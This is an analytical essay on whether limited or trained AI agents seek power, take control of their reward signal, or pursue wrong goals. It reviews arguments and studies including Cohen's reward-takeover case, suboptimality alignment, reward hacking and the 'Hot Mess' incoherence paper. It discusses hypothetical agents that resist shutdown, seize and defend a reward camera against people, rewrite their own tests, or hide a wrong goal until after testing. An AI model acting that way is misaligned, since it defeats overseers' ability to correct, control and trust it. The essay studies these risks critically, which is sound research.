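All these results count goals. To predict what a trained agent will do, we also need to know which goals training is likely to produce. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that assigns a value of 3 to being off and at most 2 to everything else. Most rearrangements of these values might make the agent avoid shutdown, but it acts on the values it has. The rearrangements matter only if slightly different training could easily have produced them.

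Thorstad also proposes replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of linked states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. With 98 dream states and two positions in the room, the best place is a dream state in 98% of arrangements. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, designers can make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland. A sensible agent might regard 98 ways of counting sheep as much the same, but in that case the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do, and we can't conclude that they will avoid shutdown just because it is a single state.

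Another objection is that an agent can want power without pursuing it whatever the consequences. Money would help most people achieve their goals, yet few rob banks, because they also care about other things. Thorstad argues that an existential catastrophe requires agents that want power enough to accept humanity's disempowerment, and that the theorems do not show that agents would want it that much.

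Another doubt is whether trained agents pursue reward at all. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has argued they generally do not, and that this is a reason for caution in applying Turner's own theorems to them. Reward changes a network during training, but the finished network may have learned some other goal, or nothing that should be called a goal.

Turner and Tadepalli give a partial reply by treating the whole training process as the decision rule and the reward function as its parameter. Their argument then doesn't need the trained agent to maximise reward, only that different rewards produce agents that aim for different outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli present this as speculation, and it leaves open how likely each reward is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers do not choose rewards at random, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful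 power-seeking.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but finds that this often predicts little, because in many situations no option clearly gives more power than the others. The idea predicts more when an agent has a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

The objections seem strong enough to rule out using the theorems to estimate the probability that an agent will resist shutdown. An agent with 99 ways to stay on and one way to switch off does not have a 99% chance of resisting. The theorems still support the weaker claim that an agent can have a reason to stay on without a strange goal or a will to live. Whether that reason is strong enough to affect the agent's behaviour depends on what it learned in training. The evidence so far, including METR's progress report, is about small amounts of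 power.

### Taking control of the reward

In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably interfere with the process that gives it reward. In Cohen and Hutter's version for The Decoder, an agent receives its reward as a number that it sees through a camera. Everything it has seen fits two hypotheses, that reward depends on how well things are going in the world or that it depends on the number that reaches the camera. The agent could test this by, for example, holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the lens. If the second hypothesis is right, it can get the most reward by controlling the camera. It would then have a reason to protect the camera from every possible threat, including people, and using more energy would always reduce the remaining risk a little.

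The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen defends in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Only the second comes close to requiring optimal planning.

| Assumption | Does it need near-optimal planning? | How an agent could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment | No, human level is enough | By never considering where its reward comes from |
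| 2. It understands what learning costs and gains, and acts rationally on this | Yes, or close to it | By staying close to human behaviour, as a quantilizer does |
| 3. It has no strong bias against the hypothesis that reward is the physical signal | No | By having seen nothing but chess boards |
| 4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply | No, but it must plan far ahead | By caring only about the near future |
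| 5. If no theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it | Partly, since the agent still has to find a way | By working in a sealed room with its operator |
| 6. It can beat weaker agents whenever winning is possible | No, but it must plan better than people | By being no more capable than people |

A short horizon can prevent the experiment. Suppose the agent normally earns 0.9 per step. Testing the camera takes 10 steps, during which it earns nothing. After the test, there is a 50% chance that it can earn 1 per step, and otherwise it goes back to earning 0.9. Over H steps, the agent expects 0.9 × H without the test and 0.95 × (H − 10) with it, so the test is worthwhile only if H is more than 190. An agent that looks 100 steps ahead would leave the camera alone, however well it planned within those 100 steps.

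Cohen limits the argument to agents that could take over the world if they wanted to, and does not expect human-level AI to be an existential danger unless it helps build something more advanced. Even with numbers chosen to favour survival, Cohen estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more. That figure combines many personal estimates, such as a 30% chance that all the relevant countries will ban such agents, so it is much less reliable than the reasoning about the camera. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) repeats the main conclusion without a probability, and only for agents whose available actions make such a takeover possible.

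Critics of the first assumption say that an agent can earn a lot of reward without trying to. Cohen accepts this for an agent that only plays chess, since it can just try to win. But to do well at a series of unfamiliar video games, playing each one 50 times, an agent has to work out what earns points in each game and then do more of it. Cohen argues that an agent that has learned to investigate its reward this way will do so elsewhere. The argument is persuasive for agents that keep learning from reward while in use, but less so for agents that stop learning before then. Cohen agrees that agents of the second kind could not run the experiment.

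Much weaker agents already interfere with their feedback on a small scale, for example when a coding agent rewrites the tests that score its work. They can do this without meeting all six assumptions, because editing a file takes little planning and doesn't require defeating anyone in a contest for control. The assumptions support the further claim that an agent would go from this kind of simple tampering to a lasting takeover.

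### More computers for the Riemann hypothesis

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The AI converts the solar system into computing hardware, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer. More hardware raises its chance of finding a proof and, once it has one, lets it check the proof again, so an agent that cares about nothing else never has a reason to stop adding hardware. Turner and colleagues credit a similar idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

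The Riemann hypothesis now has a proof, and finding it did not require converting planets into computers. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof on November 20, 2026, after working with the company's AI model Claude, and that two groups of Lean experts confirmed it the next day. The work took about six weeks and produced 17 million lines of code, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

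An earlier failure may be more relevant to Bostrom's argument. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, the same task as in Bostrom's example. The model did not solve it, but it improved a known result on a related problem.

But both cases are only weak evidence against the argument. Bostrom's AI cares only about the answer and can acquire as much hardware as it likes, whereas Claude's training covered many other things, and Alpöge steered the search in the successful attempt. The proof shows that an agent can reach a very ambitious goal with ordinary resources, but not what an agent would do if that goal were all it valued.

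### When to stop thinking

Bostrom's AI treats computation as free, and so do many ideal agents, including the uncomputable AIXI. A limited agent has to decide whether more thinking is worth it. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed in 1991 that an agent should treat a computation like any other action and estimate its value:

value of computing = expected value of acting afterwards − expected value of acting now − cost of computing

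Suppose an agent has a proof with a 10% chance of being wrong. It scores 100 for announcing a correct proof, −100 for announcing a wrong one, and 0 for staying silent. Each check subtracts 1 point, never rejects a correct proof, and has a 50% chance of finding an error if there is one. If q is the current chance of an error, another check finds one with probability q/2, and the agent then stays silent and scores 0 instead of −100. The check therefore raises the expected score by 50q, before subtracting the point for checking.

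| Checks passed | Chance that the proof is wrong | Gain from another check | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.0 | Check |
| 1 | 5.3% | 2.6 | Check |
| 2 | 2.7% | 1.4 | Check |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.7 | Announce |

The agent stops after three checks. If checks carried no penalty, another one would always have some value, and the agent would never announce its proof. With a penalty of even a millionth of a point per check, it stops after 23.

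If the agent loses 1 point per check, it expects to finish with about 85.9 points. If it could check without limit and without losing points, it would find every error and expect 90. More computing power is therefore worth at most about 4.1 points to this agent, so it has no reason to give up more than that for a planet's worth of hardware.

This result needs two qualifications. First, the 4.1 points count only what the agent would give up, and others may lose something too. If taking over other people's computers lowered its score by 2 points, the agent would do it even if the owners lost a million, unless its designers had included those losses in the score. Second, the example starts after the agent has found a proof, when each further check is worth only about half as much as the last. While the agent is still searching, a thousand times more hardware might let it find a proof it would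 otherwise miss.

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation, and deciding whether that estimate is worthwhile takes still more. In their 1995 paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided this regress by judging programs instead of individual decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program on the same machine does better, on average, in the environments it will face. They also defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would match the best program on the original machine.

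Bounded optimality is a more realistic ideal than perfect maximisation, but it does not rule out the drive to acquire computation. The definition fixes only the machine that the program starts on, so if a program can raise its score by buying or seizing other machines, the best program may do so. If the reward is faulty, a bounded-optimal program still gets as much of it as the machine allows.

### Good behaviour that depends on a limit

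Sometimes an agent behaves well only because it has not found a way to score better by behaving badly. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, calls this suboptimality alignment. The paper is about trained networks that search for plans themselves, using an objective they picked up in training, which may differ from the one their designers rewarded.

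In one of its examples, a cleaning robot has learned the goal of minimising how much stuff exists. It wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed, so it cleans the room very well, and its designers have no reason to change it. If the robot learns that the dirt is only moved elsewhere, cleaning no longer serves its goal, and it may look for something that does.

The robot's problem is a false belief, so it could become dangerous after learning a single new fact, with no extra computing power. Other agents already have the facts but have not searched long enough to put them together. Both kinds of agent can pass every test, and both may behave worse as they become more capable.

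Testing can limit this risk only if the agent's abilities stay the same. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and the agent never picks a bad plan. The developer can be 95% confident that the agent picks one in fewer than one run in 1,000. If the next version searches 100 times as much, and each extra search is another independent chance to find a bad plan and prefer it, the same test results are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

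Limits can also cause the behaviour that these warnings describe. Cohen points out that an agent with no reason to gain power might still do so because it plans poorly, but expects such mistakes to become rarer as agents improve. In suboptimality alignment, by contrast, improvement brings out the bad behaviour. Developers can test for this by giving an agent more time and information than it will have in use, but they will miss a bad plan that depends on something the agent can learn only after its release.

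## Do limited agents pursue a wrong goal or make scattered errors?

The agents in those warnings all search for the plan that best serves one goal. An agent can also act well without searching, by repeating what worked in training. If an agent searches for plans that serve the wrong goal, it should keep reaching the same bad result. An agent that relies on habit may just behave erratically in unfamiliar situations.

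### Search and habit

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes two kinds of optimiser. A direct optimiser works out an answer to each problem as it arises, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of moves. An amortised optimiser learns in advance a function that maps problems to solutions, then simply applies it. "Amortised" means that the computation used for learning is spread over all the later uses. The Go program KataGo is amortised when its network picks a move without search, and combines both methods when it searches.

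The two methods would still differ with unlimited computation. A direct optimiser would find the highest-scoring option, while an amortised one would reproduce the pattern of solutions in its training data as exactly as the data allow. According to the essay, a direct optimiser's behaviour should therefore change without limit as it gets more time, and an amortised optimiser's should stay close to its past behaviour. The main danger with an amortised optimiser is misgeneralisation, or applying a habit where it doesn't fit.

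An agent with little computation for search has to rely mostly on habits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search takes a million steps, applying a habit takes 1,000, and learning the habit takes a trillion. After about a million decisions, the habit has saved as many steps as it took to learn. If the agent has an average of 10,000 steps per decision and always applies its habit first, it can search in only 0.9% of decisions. In an online debate about whether trained networks will search, one participant said that an AI limited to 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans or a million, but then most of the work is in proposing good ones.

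The counterargument is that nobody has habits for a new problem. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computation, while one that relies on habits has to learn from millions of games. Nobody can supply millions of solved examples of an unsolved scientific problem, so an agent working on one has to break it into parts, plan experiments and change the plan when they fail. People seem to use both methods. According to the Conjecture essay, they act from habit when a task is familiar or their attention is divided, and plan when a task is new and they have the energy.

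These arguments are compatible, because an agent could use search for under 1% of its decisions, and those could still include many of the ones where a wrong goal would do the most damage.

### Search inside a trained network

A network can also learn to search, which blurs the line between the two methods. The Conjecture essay predicted that this would be difficult within a single pass through a network, because the number of layers is fixed, but easier when a model writes out its reasoning and reads it back. Researchers have since found some look-ahead within single passes. Jenner and colleagues, cited in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), found that the chess network Leela Chess Zero represents good moves up to three half-moves ahead.

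This learned search can be fragile. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. On an enlarged 40-by-40 level, the network's internal plan faded after 10 to 15 squares and it failed to solve the level. When the researchers adjusted its weights to make the plan fade less, the network solved the level.

An agent can also find the best option by search and still choose another because of a learned preference. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this failure in Leela. In some chess puzzles, the correct move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, appeared in the middle layers, but later layers replaced it. The look-ahead was working normally, but the later layers had learned to prefer safe play. Counteracting that preference recovered the correct move in 71.7% of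 these puzzles.

### Does reward become the goal?

If a trained agent does search, it matters what it searches for. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that it will usually not be reward. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network after each action. In the simplest one, the adjustment is

change in θ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, α is a small step size, R is the reward that followed, and the last term is the direction of weight change that makes action a more likely in situation s. Reward appears only as a multiplier on the update, making the agent more likely to repeat what it just did. Once training ends, the network need not represent reward at all.

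Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that led the robot to recognise the rubbish, pick it up and carry it. The robot may later understand that the button produces reward. But if it never pressed the button during training, training never reinforced pressing it, however much reward that would have produced. Turner would call the robot a reward optimiser only if it reliably chose reward over the task when it could not have both.

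One objection is that some learning methods provably converge to the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that the proofs don't apply to real agents, because a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Another objection is that training selects agents that earn a lot of reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects earns as much as one that seeks reward.

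The reply about selection shows that training doesn't single out reward as the goal, but an agent could still learn to pursue it. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about it. Turner said in 2022 that the essay had not analysed this case. The argument also fails for planners that choose actions by their predicted reward, since reward is their target by design. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports that the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms.

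Reward hacking doesn't settle the dispute. A coding agent that rewrites its tests may be pursuing reward, or it may have learned to make tests pass by any means. Either would be a consistent but wrong goal.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how consistent models' errors are. They gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

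error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. The paper defines incoherence as total variance divided by total error across a set of questions. Incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

The table applies this to an invented question with four options, where A is correct. An answer has a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. Its error is its squared distance from the correct answer, so every wrong answer has an error of 2.

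| Answers over many tries | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A half the time, B half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.187 | 93% |

The paper's main results for multiple-choice questions use KL divergence instead of squared distance, but the two measures gave similar results. For programming tasks, the team recorded which tests the code passed in each run. Incoherence then equals the chance that a test that failed in one run would pass in another.

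The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks were:

- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions
- MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, from which they used 5,700
- SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software problems
- questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

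Each question received at least 30 answers. On one question about disconnection, chosen because it showed some of the highest variance, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every try.

### Longer reasoning

Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions for every model and type of task. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the team split the answers to each question at the median length of reasoning. The longer half was much more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same. Incoherence can differ even when accuracy is equal. For example, a program that always passes one test and always fails another has the same average score as one that passes each test half the time, but the first program's incoherence is 0% and the second's is 50%.

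*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that the scatter may come from the questions rather than the models. A short argument may support only one or two of the options, while longer arguments can make more of them look plausible.

The paper also found that incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4 when the team gave the models a larger reasoning budget, which fits this criticism. Long reasoning is therefore a sign that a model's answer may be unreliable, but the results don't show that making a model think longer causes scattered errors.

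Averaging answers reduces variance but not bias. The team collected 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32, and variance fell in inverse proportion to group size. If bias² and variance start out equal, averaging 32 answers cuts incoherence, the share of error due to variance, from 50% to 3%. Averaging is little help to an agent whose actions can't be undone, because it can't act 32 times and average the results.

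### Larger models

Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made less incoherent errors on easy MMLU questions and more incoherent errors on the hardest group, though the second trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed similar patterns, but Meta's Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

The paper also includes an older survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This is evidence about how people use these words, but only weak evidence about AI.

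The team's most direct test of whether a network learns the right goal before it learns to pursue it reliably used networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. It went as follows:

1. A simple hand-written optimiser moved through a four-dimensional space towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, always in steps of length 0.005. It produced 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each.
2. The networks learned to predict the digits of the next step from the current position.
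3. Each trained network then started from 4,096 new points and took 2,048 steps, using its own predictions.
4. The team compared the final positions with the true lowest point.

Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to follow it over long sequences.

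This conclusion has two weaknesses. First, the networks always chose their most probable output, so the variance comes from different starting points, not from repeated attempts at one task. Second, even a perfect copy of the optimiser should score as highly incoherent. Because its step length is fixed, it keeps stepping back and forth across the lowest point, and the small errors that remain differ in direction between starting points and nearly cancel out. Part of the trend may therefore reflect the optimiser that the networks copied.

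### Is incoherence the right measure?

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by the forum user RobertM, objects that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as almost perfectly incoherent despite making hardly any errors, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would score as perfectly coherent. Bias can also come from inability, as in the optimiser experiment, where the small networks missed the lowest point because they were weak, not because they were aiming somewhere else. A commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random, so a perfect player's moves would look scattered.

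One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The revised paper calls the measure "error-incoherence". In another comment, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, apologised for sloppy wording in the accompanying blog post but defended the research. He argued that RobertM confuses how often models fail with how they fail. AI companies work hard to reduce errors overall, but they don't particularly try to change how those errors divide between bias and variance. He also pointed out that two of the three comparisons by intelligence or size found more incoherence in the more intelligent or larger systems. However, those two comparisons, the survey and the optimiser experiment, are weaker than the third.

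They also disagree about an AI that hides a wrong goal and waits for a chance to act on it. Sohl-Dickstein says the goal would show up as bias, because the AI would consistently achieve something people don't want. That is true only if the AI acts on the goal during testing, since otherwise the tests show no error. Even if it acts on the goal in 1% of test runs, in the same way each time, the measure gives an incoherence of 99%, by the same arithmetic as in the third row of the table.

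A commenter who defended the paper gave a better reason to care about the result, which is that a system with strong general abilities and a wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, like a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence that a system is not of this kind. The commenter called this extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI, which seems right.

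### Three kinds of training error

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, reach a much more worrying conclusion from another breakdown of errors. They criticise the assumption that a trained system satisfies the objective its developers trained it on. It falls short in three ways:

- Approximation error arises because a network of limited size cannot represent the best possible policy.
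- Estimation error arises because the training data differ from the situations the system will face. A network that has seen insects mostly on leaves may fail to recognise one on a pavement.
- Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best network for the data.

Suppose the best possible policy would score 100 on the real task. The best network of the chosen size scores 97, the network that best fits the training data scores 92, and training produces one that scores 90. The three errors are the gaps between successive scores, which are 3, 5 and 2.

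The paper states that none of the three can be negative, but optimisation error can be. Stopping training early may produce a network that fits the training data less well but scores 94 on the real task. The optimisation error is then −2, another case where an incomplete search helps. The total still cannot be negative, and in practice it is almost never zero, so the paper is right that trained systems do not exactly satisfy their objectives.

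The objective is also only a proxy for what developers want. Maier and colleagues argue from these two gaps that developers need a fixed limit on optimisation, which could be set by stopping training early or restricting the size of the network. They reason that optimising a proxy strongly can make the true result worse, depending on how often very large errors occur. Developers can't tell in advance where the decline begins, because nobody can write down the true objective. The paper adds that a capable agent pursuing the wrong objective would resist correction, and that losing control of it could be irreversible.

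The argument works only if the gap between the proxy and the true value is large somewhere the agent can reach. If the proxy never differs from the true value by more than ε, the highest-scoring option is worth at most 2ε less than the best one, however hard the agent searches, because the proxy can underrate the best option by at most ε and overrate the chosen one by at most ε. Maier and colleagues think a large gap within the agent's reach is likely, because human preferences have many aspects that a proxy leaves out. That is plausible, but their argument for it is informal, and they call harmful over-optimisation only a "plausible default".

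Of the three training errors, only estimation error changes what the system is trained to do. The other two also count against the conclusion, because a network that is too small, or that stopped training too soon, is less able to push the proxy to an extreme. The limits that the paper recommends would work by making these two errors larger.

Developers can't tell where to limit optimisation if they don't know the point at which it becomes dangerous. They could check results against human judgement during training and watch for a decline, as they would for an ordinary product. The best reply is that this fails if the first clear sign of trouble is a loss of control. So the argument for limiting optimisation supports leaving a wide margin when mistakes would be irreversible, but not a general limit.

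### Telling the pictures apart

Each picture predicts something different as models improve.

| Picture | Prediction for better models | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly habits | Failures stay close to past behaviour and cluster in unfamiliar situations | Extra time to think changes the agent's actions very little |
| Search for a wrong goal | The agent gets better at reaching the same unwanted result | When researchers block one route, the agent finds another |
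| Scattered errors | Failures become rarer, but those on long tasks differ from run to run | Repeating the task usually gives a different result |
| Over-optimised proxy | The score keeps rising while true performance falls | The same flaw appears in most runs and grows with training |

A single agent could fit several rows, depending on the task. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers and believe their objectives were not badly specified, so their results provide little evidence about the last row. When the objective is badly specified, they expect that flaw to cause most errors in very capable models. They conclude in their blog summary that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention, so their view is closer to that of Maier and colleagues than the two titles suggest. Some reward hacking is consistent, such as o3's repeated plans to hack the same task.

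A more informative measure would be how often two failed runs end in the same result. In the table of invented answers, two wrong answers always agree in the third row and agree a third of the time in the fourth, but incoherence is almost the same in both, at 90% and 93%. For agents, researchers would have to compare results rather than individual actions, because an agent with a stable goal may reach it by a different route each time. They would also have to repeat the test with more thinking time and new information, since a wrong goal may not affect behaviour until the agent learns how to act on it.

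## Does computational hardness limit the harm a misaligned optimiser can do?

An agent with the wrong goal can do great harm only if it finds plans that work. Several writers argue from complexity theory that important problems get harder so quickly with size that even a very clever machine will do little better than people. If they are right, a wrong goal matters less than some have warned, because the agent will make little progress towards it.

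### The case for a limit

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern quotes two of these writers at length before arguing against them. One, the technologist Ramez Naam, points out that simulating molecules is still hard, even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s. Even the fastest and least accurate methods need four times as much computation when the problem doubles in size. Naam expects designing intelligence to be similar. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence being designed, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, so there would be no runaway improvement.

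Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argues that some mathematical problems are provably so complicated that computers will always struggle with them. He concludes that people who can work at the boundary of what computers can solve need not fear running out of work.

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, argues more broadly in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that nobody can prove anything about what a superintelligence could do, because "intelligence" has no technical definition. Hardness has one, and it applies to every solver, however clever. In Adams's view, people who worry about AI tend to assume it has godlike computing ability and then ask whether it could seize the power grid, when even ordinary aims run into hard problems such as finding the shortest tour or packing the most valuable items into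 a bag with a weight limit. Engineers could also use hard problems to build obstacles for AI, as cryptographers do for attackers. Adams does not claim to have proved that cryptography's methods carry over to AI safety, but thinks that anyone who proposes drastic controls on AI should offer a theory at least as rigorous.

### The argument in steps

Gwern reconstructs the reasoning roughly like this:

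1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or harder.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only slightly more reward.
5. Slightly more reward makes little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that became the best agent in the world would have little long-run effect.
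7. If each AI has little effect, so do all of them together.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Gwern thinks that premises 1 to 5 are all questionable or false.

Even if most tasks are NP-hard, agents are not limited to solving small ones. Finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is NP-hard, but the hard part is finding the exact optimum on every map, which few agents need to do. Researchers have solved a problem with 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007, they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the optimum, or at most 474 metres too long for every 1,000 kilometres.

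Planning from a list of facts and actions is PSPACE-complete in general, but a planner that Jussi Rintanen described in 2012 solved a satellite problem with 989,250 possible actions. It turned the problem into a puzzle like 3-SAT, with almost 20 million switches and 70 million conditions, and found a solution without taking back a single choice. Ryan Williams says in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* that people solve such puzzles "all the time in practice", although nobody knew how to do much better in the worst case than trying every setting.

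An agent can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. For example, a warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow barcodes on the floor. And problems that arise in nature are usually not the worst case. Naam mentions that some versions of protein folding are exponentially difficult, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well. Evolution favours proteins that fold reliably, so their shapes are probably much easier to predict than that of an arbitrary chain of the same length.

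Myhrvold's examples are also less convincing now. He names chess and Go as AI's most impressive successes, but both games, when generalised to boards of any size, are at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. No method can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, but that has not stopped AI from doing work that mathematicians do either. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys the 722 AI-written manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, which cover 372 families of problems.

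### How much is a slight lead worth?

The claim that the best agent will be only slightly ahead (premise 3) is right when agents run the same exponential method and differ only in hardware. If the method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, a trillion steps are enough for size 39, and a million times as many are enough only for size 59. A better method can make a much larger difference. One that takes 1.1ⁿ steps is still exponential, but it can solve problems of size 289 in a trillion steps.

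Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, argues that P ≠ NP would limit human brains as much as computers. He says that to defeat humanity, machines would only need imperfect rules of thumb that work better than people's, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

Small leads can also bring large rewards, contrary to premise 4. If a delivery company with a 3% profit margin cuts its costs by 1.5%, its profit rises by almost half. In chess, Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at about 2882, while a program that was probably the best of 2016 was rated 3358. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. If we ignore draws, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time.

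Advantages also compound, which counts against premise 5. An advantage of 1% a year grows to 64% after 50 years. An AI can also change a great deal without being better than people at any single task, because its owner can copy it onto as many machines as they can afford, whereas training a human Go champion takes 15 years or more.

Naam's figure of 70% is also flawed. It is √2 divided by 2, because under Naam's rule an AI with an intelligence of 2 can build one of √2, or about 1.41. But the same rule would have limited the original team, with an intelligence of 1, to building an AI of 1, and in the example it built one of 2. If we correct for this by letting an agent of intelligence x build a successor of 2√x, the AI of 2 builds one of 2.83, which builds one of 3.36, and the series levels off at 4. If the difficulty instead grows exponentially, as eˣ, the series levels off at about 3.15.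 Improvement still stops, as Naam expects, but at three or four times the original team's level. Adams could fairly object that nobody knows what an intelligence of 4 means. The calculation also assumes fixed computing power, and Gwern points out that a capable agent could acquire more.

I think these replies show that the argument does not prove AI must be weak. Complexity classes do not settle whether AI will be weak or powerful.

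### When even a rough answer is hard to find

Much of the reply depends on approximation, so a defender of the argument can point to problems that are hard even to approximate. Suppose a city wants as few cameras as possible, with one on at least one end of every street. This problem, vertex cover, is NP-hard, but a simple method never uses more than twice the minimum. It picks any street with no camera at either end, puts cameras at both ends, and repeats until no such street is left. The picked streets never share a junction, so any solution needs at least one separate camera for each of them, and the method uses two. It can use exactly twice the minimum, for example when five streets meet at one junction and touch nowhere else, where one camera is enough and the method uses two.

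Guaranteeing much better than this is hard, and the main tool for proving that hardness is the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, from the early 1990s. It states that anyone with a solution to an NP problem can write it in a format that lets a checker test it by reading only a few randomly chosen bits. The checker always accepts a correct proof, and it rejects any supposed proof of a false claim at least half the time.

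Each possible check is a condition on a few bits. If the original problem has a solution, some string of bits meets all the conditions; if it has none, no string meets more than half. A fast method that could always tell these two cases apart would therefore solve the original problem. A commenter on *The Unique Games Conjecture and FAI*, an old forum post about AI safety, explains that, by arguments of this kind, no fast method can guarantee a vertex cover within about 1.3 times the minimum unless P = NP. Later work raised the figure to about 1.41, which still left a gap between that figure and 2.

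### The Unique Games Conjecture

In 2002, Subhash Khot proposed a way to close such gaps. In a unique game, every node of a network gets one of k colours, and each link has a rule by which the colour at either end determines the only colour permitted at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by choosing a colour for one node, following the rules through the network, and starting again with another colour if they clash.

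This method fails if even the best colouring breaks 1% of the rules. If those rules are scattered at random, a chain of 100 links avoids them all only 37% of the time. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states the Unique Games Conjecture as the claim that, for any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some colouring obeys at least 1 − ε of the rules from games in which every colouring obeys less than ε of them. For ε = 1%, these thresholds are at least 99% and less than 1%.

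The conjecture implies that the simple camera method is essentially the best possible, because no fast method can guarantee any fixed factor below 2 unless P = NP. It has a similar consequence for Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a method that guarantees at least 87.8% of the best result. It works in two stages:

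1. It gives each node an arrow in a space with many dimensions. A link whose arrows are at an angle θ scores (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Computers can find the highest-scoring arrangement quickly, and its total is never below that of the best split.
2. It cuts the space in two with a random plane. The plane separates two arrows with probability θ/π.

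The guarantee is the lowest possible ratio between the chance of separation and the score:

(θ/π) / ((1 − cos θ)/2)

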